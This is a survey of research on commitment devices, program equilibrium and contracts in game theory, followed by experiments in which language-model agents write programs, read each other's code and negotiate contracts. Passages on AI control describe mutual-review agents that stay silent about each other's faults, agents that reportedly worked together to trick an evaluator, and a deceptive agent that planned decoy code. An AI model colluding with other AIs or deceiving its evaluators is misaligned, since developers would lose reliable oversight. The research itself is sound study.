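In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation (3, 3), mutual defection (1, 1) and lopsided splits such as (3.67, 1). To reach the lopsided split, both players submit a lottery in which they both cooperate if the result is below one third, and otherwise player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. If their numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 1.5 and the result is its fractional part, 0.5, so player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 3 a third of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages 3.67, while player 2 averages 1. If player 2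 submits anything else, player 1 defects, and player 2 still gets at most 1.

The shared draw matters when players would like to take turns but will play only once. In another of Kalai and colleagues' games, a trend setter and a copier can each sell one of two styles or give up the market. If only one gives up, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give up, both get 0. If both stay and choose their styles at random, they average 2 each. A shared coin toss to decide who gives up would give each an average of 5. With programs that draw their random numbers separately, as in Tennenholtz's version of program equilibrium, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each. To reach it, each gives up with probability 3/8, so sometimes both stay or both give up, and their combined payoff is then less than 10.

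In this game, the copier does well by matching the trend setter's style, so the trend setter can punish him only with a fallback style he can't foresee. She therefore picks her fallback at random when she submits her device, and the rules don't let his device react to her choice.

Conditional commitments can replace communication. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must dig for it together. They live at two different places of the three, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that each can choose between two devices to go in their place. A stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. A flexible one goes to the other person's home if it meets a stubborn device, and to the third place if it meets another flexible one. Each person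 chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, so the devices always go to the right place.

The range of outcomes is narrower when players have private information that they could misreport. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that conditional commitments can support the feasible payoffs that give players no reason to misreport what they know. That restriction can rule out efficiency. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed, for example, that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation may fail to trade even when both could gain. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to players who can prove what they know and make their disclosure conditional, which makes some of the lost efficient outcomes achievable again.

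### Why the theorem predicts so little

The theorem allows both mutual defection, where the players' payoffs total 2, and mutual cooperation, where they total 6. The same set of commitment devices supports both outcomes, so the theorem shows that good outcomes are possible but gives no reason to expect one.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large pile of contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any of them, but a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If they didn't talk, they would hardly ever choose the same contract. Kalai and colleagues think that non-binding conversation makes this fairly likely. That seems right when the parties mainly want to agree, but the buyer and seller also want different prices.

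If one player can commit first, conversation matters less. Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that she has already submitted the lottery worth 3.67 to her, adjusted slightly so that player 2 gets a little more than 1. He can't do better than accept it. Her commitment raises the players' total from 2 to about 4.67, but she gets nearly all of the gain, and the total is still well below 6. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because no other feasible outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.

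A designer could instead offer players a more limited set of devices. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets that support only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. Xiong (2018) claims in a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with the folk theorem. As the lopsided split shows, such a protocol could still leave one player with almost none of the gain. Someone must also be able to choose the protocol and keep the players from using other devices.

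A population of programs might settle the matter without a designer. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But programs in their model can only cooperate or defect, not propose a shared lottery, so the simulations don't show how a program that demanded a lopsided split would fare.

### Promises to pay

A leader who can also demand payment wants the total gain to be as large as possible, because she can collect all of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 can offer to cooperate on condition that player 2 binds himself to cooperate and to pay her just under 2. She ends up with almost 5 and he with slightly more than 1. The total is now 6, but the split is even more unequal than before.

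Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people whose actions affect each other will bargain to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining is free. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied this argument in games where players first make binding promises to pay each other specified amounts, depending on what everyone does. Players can promise payments but can't demand them. Jackson and Wilkie found that such promises don't always lead to efficiency, even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

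In the main example, two people each decide whether to contribute to something they both use. A contribution costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and a second is worth another 3 to each.

| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promised the other 2 for contributing, neither could gain by holding back, and both could get 2. But suppose player 2 has made this promise. Player 1 can now do better by promising him 1.10 for every contribution, including her own. The promises change the game to this:

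| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Don't contribute** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

One player promises to pay the other when she herself contributes. This cancels more than half of what he offered her, so she no longer wants to contribute. He still gains 0.1 by contributing alone. She ends up with 2.9 and he with 0.1, for a total of 3 instead of 4.

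Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most she could secure if she were the only one who could make promises. In this game it is 3, because she could pay the other player slightly more than 1 to contribute while contributing nothing herself. They prove that in a two-player game, players who don't randomize can reach an outcome only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the game offers at most 4 in total. The players therefore choose their promises at random, and the result is inefficient.

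Mutual cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma just passes the test. A player who defects and pays the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate gets just under the 3 that mutual cooperation gives. If mutual cooperation gave each player 2.9, it would fail the test.

Promises of payment can also eliminate an efficient equilibrium. In one example, the players can get 2 each in equilibrium, but either could use promises to steer play towards an outcome that gives her 3 and the other player nothing. Once both can make promises, the outcome worth 2 each is no longer an equilibrium. In other games, promises help. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can promise to pay player 2 an amount of 2 if player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A. Player 2 then prefers A whatever player 1 does, so both choose A and player 1 never has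 to pay.

The timing of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that more of the efficient outcomes of a certain type survive when two players take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that where free contracting fails, one should expect other institutions to develop, such as limits on which contracts people may write.

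People are less willing to accept a minimal share of the gains than these models assume. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which one person could offer another a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, the proposer should keep most of the gain and the responder should accept. Binding payments reduced conflict, but proposers made more equal offers than predicted, and 30 percent of responders rejected binding offers. Programs need not behave this way unless their owners want them to refuse bad deals.

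Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to payments. They do so partly in the hope that such promises would allow more cooperation between agents. But their opening example shows that the leader's best commitment can be bad for the players as a whole. In this table, the leader picks the column and her payoff comes first.

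| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom and gets 0, while the follower plays Middle and gets 2. The leader would like the follower to play Left. Her best plan is to commit to playing Top one third of the time and to pay him 1 whenever she plays Bottom and he plays Left. Each of his three actions then gives him an expected payoff of two thirds, and he plays Left if he breaks the tie in her favour. Compared with the outcome without commitment, she gains one third, he loses four thirds, and their total payoff falls from 2 to 1.

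With one follower, a computer can find the best such commitment quickly. With two or more followers who respond at the same time, the problem is NP-hard, but it becomes easy again if the leader can also send each follower private signals about what to do. The problem is also hard with a single follower if that follower has private information. A leader facing many followers, such as a government or a large company, may therefore settle for a commitment that is far from her best. These results don't show whether that would be better or worse for everyone else.

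### Cooperation at other people's expense

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits the players, but it can harm people outside the game. In the duopoly, two firms that share a monopoly earn 1/8 each instead of the 1/9 they earn by competing, which is a Pareto improvement for the firms. Buyers lose more than the firms gain, so total welfare, including that of buyers, falls from 4/9 to 3/8. Programs could easily enforce this cartel. Each would produce 1/4 if the other program was committed to doing the same, and 1/3 otherwise. A firm that submitted a different program would earn at most 1/9.

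Shops already use a conditional commitment with the same effect. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that offers a product for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes this promise, a price cut no longer wins customers from the others. Economists showed in the 1980s that charging the monopoly price can then be each seller's best choice, whatever the others charge. If the two firms in the duopoly set prices and customers always went to the cheaper one, competition would drive the price to zero and buyers would gain 1/2. With price matching, the price can stay at 1/2, and buyers gain 1/8.

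The blockchain fee auction fits the same pattern, since Carol's contract raised the three bidders' total from $6 to $17 by taking $12 from the miner.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats collusion as a separate way for groups of AI systems to fail, alongside conflict and failure to coordinate. Collusion arises where people want the agents to compete, as in markets. Several proposals for controlling AI systems also depend on agents working against each other. In one, two agents argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and in another, one agent checks the other's work.

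Two agents that review each other's work can each report the other's faults or keep quiet. If each has an incentive to report but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which silence counts as cooperation. With the usual payoffs, mutual silence raises the agents' total from 2 to 6. If two faults go unreported and each lowers the developer's payoff by 10, total welfare including the developer falls from 2 to −14. Commitment devices that let two strangers trust each other would also let these agents trust each other to stay silent.

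Duclaux and colleagues mention recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that shared the goal of tricking an evaluator worked together, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This suggests agents may collude without any device that binds them. If so, removing such devices would not be enough to stop collusion, although adding them could make it more reliable.

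### Whether more commitment power is good

Hammond and colleagues list the difficulty of making credible commitments as a source of risk, because it can keep AI systems, and people who deal with them, from reaching agreements that would benefit both. They also list limiting commitment power as a possible way to reduce risk. These points are compatible, but they show why there is probably no general answer to whether greater commitment power improves social welfare.

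The argument in favour is that conditional commitments let agents cooperate when they otherwise couldn't. People who deal with each other for years can cooperate without binding themselves, since each can punish the other later. Two AI agents acting for strangers may meet only once, but conditional commitments give them the same range of outcomes as a long relationship. These commitments also let agents settle disputes without fighting, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, hope that AI assistants could find common ground that people had been unable to reach. Since nobody has to commit, the original game's equilibria remain available.

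The right to decline protects a player from his own commitments but not from other people's. Under the folk theorem, he is sure of only the payoff he can secure on his own, which may be much less than he would get if nobody could commit. In Conitzer's game, the follower can secure only 0.5 but gets 1 without commitment. In the coin game, player 1 can trigger the disaster whatever player 2 does, so player 2 can't guarantee his own survival. This wasn't a danger before player 1 could commit, because she would never have wanted to trigger the disaster.

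Commitment power is also unlikely to reach everyone at once. A player who has it first can take most of the gain, and even more if she can demand payment. Gabriel and colleagues worry more generally that advanced assistants will give their users abilities that other people lack, and they want designers to consider non-users. There are also the older objections that commitments can collide and that nobody can correct a mistaken one.

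Supporters could reply that these objections apply only to particular commitments. Courts already enforce some commitments and not others. They enforce a contract of sale, but in most countries they won't enforce an agreement to fix prices or a promise made at gunpoint. A similar rule for software might enforce only agreements that both sides have signed. If neither side could bind itself in any other way, each would sign only if it expected to do at least as well as in the original game. The rule would stop player 1 from using the disaster device, but it would still permit cartels, so outsiders would need separate protection.

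A rule that allows promises but not threats is harder to apply to code than to contracts in court. A smart contract doesn't need a judge to enforce it, and the owner of a private computer can write a threat without asking anyone. The same few lines of code that read another program and respond to it can reward cooperation or punish a refusal to pay. To tell a promise from a threat, an inspector would have to know what the owner would have done without the program, which the code doesn't show.

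## What AI agents do when they can read code or bind themselves

Researchers designed programs such as DupocBot by hand. Language models can now write such programs, read each other's code and negotiate contracts, so researchers can observe what AI agents do with commitment devices.

### Programs that language models write

Reading an opponent's code is hard even for people who know the theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the top programs did not use their opponents' code. A follow-up tournament in 2014 let programs simulate their opponents instead.

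In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models do better. They gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when random strings replaced the names in the code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. The programs came from a public library, so the models may have seen them in training and might still have recognized them with the names changed.

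In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi-K2 played ten matches. Before each match, each agent wrote a plan in words and turned it into a program. The two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both programs scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. While running, each program could read the other's current code and the moves so far. After each match, the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs.

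The agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three objectives. Some were told only to maximize their score. Others were told to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but were allowed to defend themselves. The rest were allowed to mislead the opponent, for example through the way they wrote their code.

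All three types scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents to some extent, but deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only type that often used feints. From the second match on, about 90 percent of the agents' programs reacted to the opponent's previous one.

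One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, and it wanted to hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program predicts the opponent's step but contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The instructions for the programming stage forbade comments, which may explain why the comment is missing.

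The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat, which responds only to the opponent's moves. It is therefore hard to say what code-reading contributed, because tit for tat can sustain a good deal of cooperation in a ten-round match even if neither program can read the other. Single-round matches would separate the effect of code-reading from that of tit for tat, because the programs would have no earlier moves to respond to.

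The clearest cooperation rate comes from a separate test with DeepSeek-V3. Two agents each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs, a more tolerant version of copy-matching. The agents did not coordinate beforehand, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten 20-round matches. After a round of mutual cooperation, a program cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so two programs that followed this advice without comparing code could have produced similar figures.

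Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to see which objective would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas cooperating in the Coin Game, which is played on a grid, requires a more complicated program.

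In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (August 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. This lets players state conditions that are hard to program, but it makes the outcome depend on the model's interpretation.

### Replying to the other agent's code

A language model can also read the other agent's code while writing its own program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write the best reply it could to another agent's program. Their software ran the reply and returned any error messages and a record of the games, which the model used to revise its program. Then the other agent did the same.

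The test used three games in which both players choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. In the hardest, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The agents reached the best outcome in all three games within one revision.

These games don't need commitment, since the same result is best for both agents. Code-reading alone also can't explain the success in the hardest game. If one program chooses the second action, the best reply is also the second action, which gives each player 7. The agents would then be stuck there, since neither could gain by changing alone. The model probably chose the first action because the payoffs showed that 11 was the best result.

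The fourth task was harder. Two agents had to move around a grid and pick up food, and each item required both to act at once. Some runs came close to the best possible score of about 0.55, but the average fluctuated widely and fell in the later revisions. Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of programs, which appeared at the sixteenth step. These programs, unlike those in a program game, didn't read each other when they ran, so their cooperation couldn't depend on the code they faced.

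### Agents that learn to commit

Before language models could write contracts, researchers gave simple contracts to agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Adrian Hutter had found that making learning agents transparent to each other was not enough for them to settle on cooperation.

In 2022, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a co-author let learning agents agree to contracts that transfer rewards between them. For example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 could agree that anyone who defects must transfer 2 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does.

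Christoffersen, Hadfield-Menell and new co-authors extended this work to the video game Minecraft in 2023. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that the agents in this line of research bargained only over a number in a fixed contract, such as the size of the payment. They could not decide what the contract should cover.

Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to actions without any payments. Each step of their game has three stages:

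1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the whole set.
3. If everyone commits, the game carries out the proposed actions. If anyone declines, all the agents choose freely.

An agent can safely propose to cooperate, because it can decline if the other agent proposes to defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although mutual defection remains one.

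Unlike most learning agents, which treat the others as part of their environment, these agents calculated how a change in their own proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version they knew how the others made decisions, and in another they had to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

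They compared this method with three others. In the first, agents learned independently and had no commitment device. In the second, a mediator that wanted to maximize the agents' total payoff could act for them. The third used contracts with payments, based on the 2022 work.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, the agents that could commit learned to cooperate. Their total payoff was −2, compared with −4 for independent agents and for agents with payment contracts. Agents with a mediator had the second-best total, but when the mediator had to respect the agents' own interests, they didn't settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The agents that could commit defected whenever they failed to reach an agreement, so their cooperation depended on the commitment device rather than on a general willingness to cooperate.

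Another game shows why it can matter how far ahead agents commit. If only one agent acts selfishly in a round, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. A commitment for one round can't make both better off. But if the agents commit to taking turns, each gains 1 every two rounds, or 8 over the 16 rounds of the game before discounting. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to do this, and agents using the other methods did not.

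Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of two, three, five and ten agents that could each contribute to a common fund. The dominant strategy was to contribute nothing. With the penalty for harmful proposals, the agents accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals in groups of all four sizes.

The comparison doesn't measure the value of the commitment device alone, because the agents that had it also learned differently. Having a device isn't always enough. In the test of payment contracts, the learning agents never found a contract that both would accept, and Zhu and colleagues think the method needs a carefully chosen set of contracts and hand-made rules.

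### Contracts that language models negotiate

Wyse and colleagues let language models decide what to put in a contract. In their game, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has chips of mainly one colour. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, but nothing if it doesn't get there.

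The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. The rate of broken promises ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. Not all of these breaches were deliberate, because a player might have run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate before the game. In one version, another model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to accept. The game made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. In the other version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a model judged at each move whether it applied.

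The contracts mattered most clearly on boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other:

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61 percent |
| Contract turned into data that the game could execute | 79 percent |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46 percent |

Contracts in ordinary language and executable contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. Players needed four, so they still had to trade afterwards. Those with a contract in ordinary language made half as many additional deals as those with an executable one. When they turned down a deal, they nearly always gave the contract as the reason, although it didn't cover everything they needed. An agreement can therefore do harm if the parties overestimate what it covers.

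On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and earn up to 70 points. It lost 5 points for every chip it gave away, so it had no reason to help unless it got more in return. Executable contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for more, but about half of these contracts assigned both players the same number of squares.

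When the players could instead agree to transfer points at the end, the contracts became much less equal. In 39 percent of contracts on these boards, only one player was due to receive anything from the other. Stronger players that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average. This is closer to the theory, in which a player who can demand a transfer takes most of the gain.

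Each model played only against a copy of itself, which may make agreement easier than between agents from different companies. In this experiment and the one by Zhu and colleagues, the researchers' software enforced every agreement. The agents couldn't switch it off or lie about what it was running, so neither study tests whether commitments would hold if an agent tried to escape them. Because a commitment took effect only with everyone's consent, no agent could use one as a threat.

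### How much of the cooperation the device explains

Measuring what a device contributes requires comparing the same models with and without it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models were told to maximize their own points and played every possible opponent in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma.

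When they played a game only once and had no device, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time. With a contract, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. With a mediator, each player could let a public program act for it. A suitable mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. Two further arrangements did not bind the players. In one, the same players met repeatedly. In the other, players changed partners but could see a new partner's record.

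In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the results after replicator dynamics have made the more successful models more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with the partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
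| New partners, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators account for nearly all the cooperation in a single game. They add only 0.1 to 0.2 over repeated play at first, and almost nothing once the successful models have spread. That initial gain is uncertain because the result for repeated play has a margin of error of 0.14. Binding commitments therefore seem most valuable to agents that will meet only once.

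These differences are informative because theory doesn't predict them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller version of the records can all support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The models' behavior under each arrangement depended on whether they could find the better equilibrium.

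GPT-4o cooperated most without the devices but scored lowest with contracts and mediators. It sometimes recognized the best action but picked one at random to stay unpredictable. The other models mostly explained their cooperation by self-interest and often mentioned equilibrium strategies. They did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect is overrepresented in the training data, so they may have learned this reasoning from textbooks. The models played only for points. An agent that could lose real money might negotiate more carefully or look harder for a way out of a contract.

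Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, seem to conclude the opposite, that language models tend to cooperate without any device. In one of their games, agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each paid what it bid. When instructed to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium, as the models in single games did.

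The agents cooperated when the instructions described a game of ten rounds and explained that everyone would gain if all the agents lowered their bids. The instructions also told them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. In one example, two agents each bid 0.5 and earned 0.5. If both had bid 0.1, each would still have received half the capacity but earned 0.9. The bidders' total payoff would have risen from 1 to 1.8, but the network operator's revenue would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, so this cooperation resembles a cartel.

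The two studies are compatible because the bidders played repeatedly and had detailed instructions for how to cooperate. Since the instructions supplied the strategy, the experiment shows that the model could follow it but gives little evidence of whether the model would have found it unaided. With more than two bidders, they came close to the best joint outcome only if they could see individual bids and not just the total.

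Yao and colleagues fitted a model to the agents' behaviour and written reasoning. In this model, an agent gives less weight to the others' payoffs as the last round approaches, and almost none after another agent breaks the pattern. An enforced contract, by contrast, would still hold in the last round.
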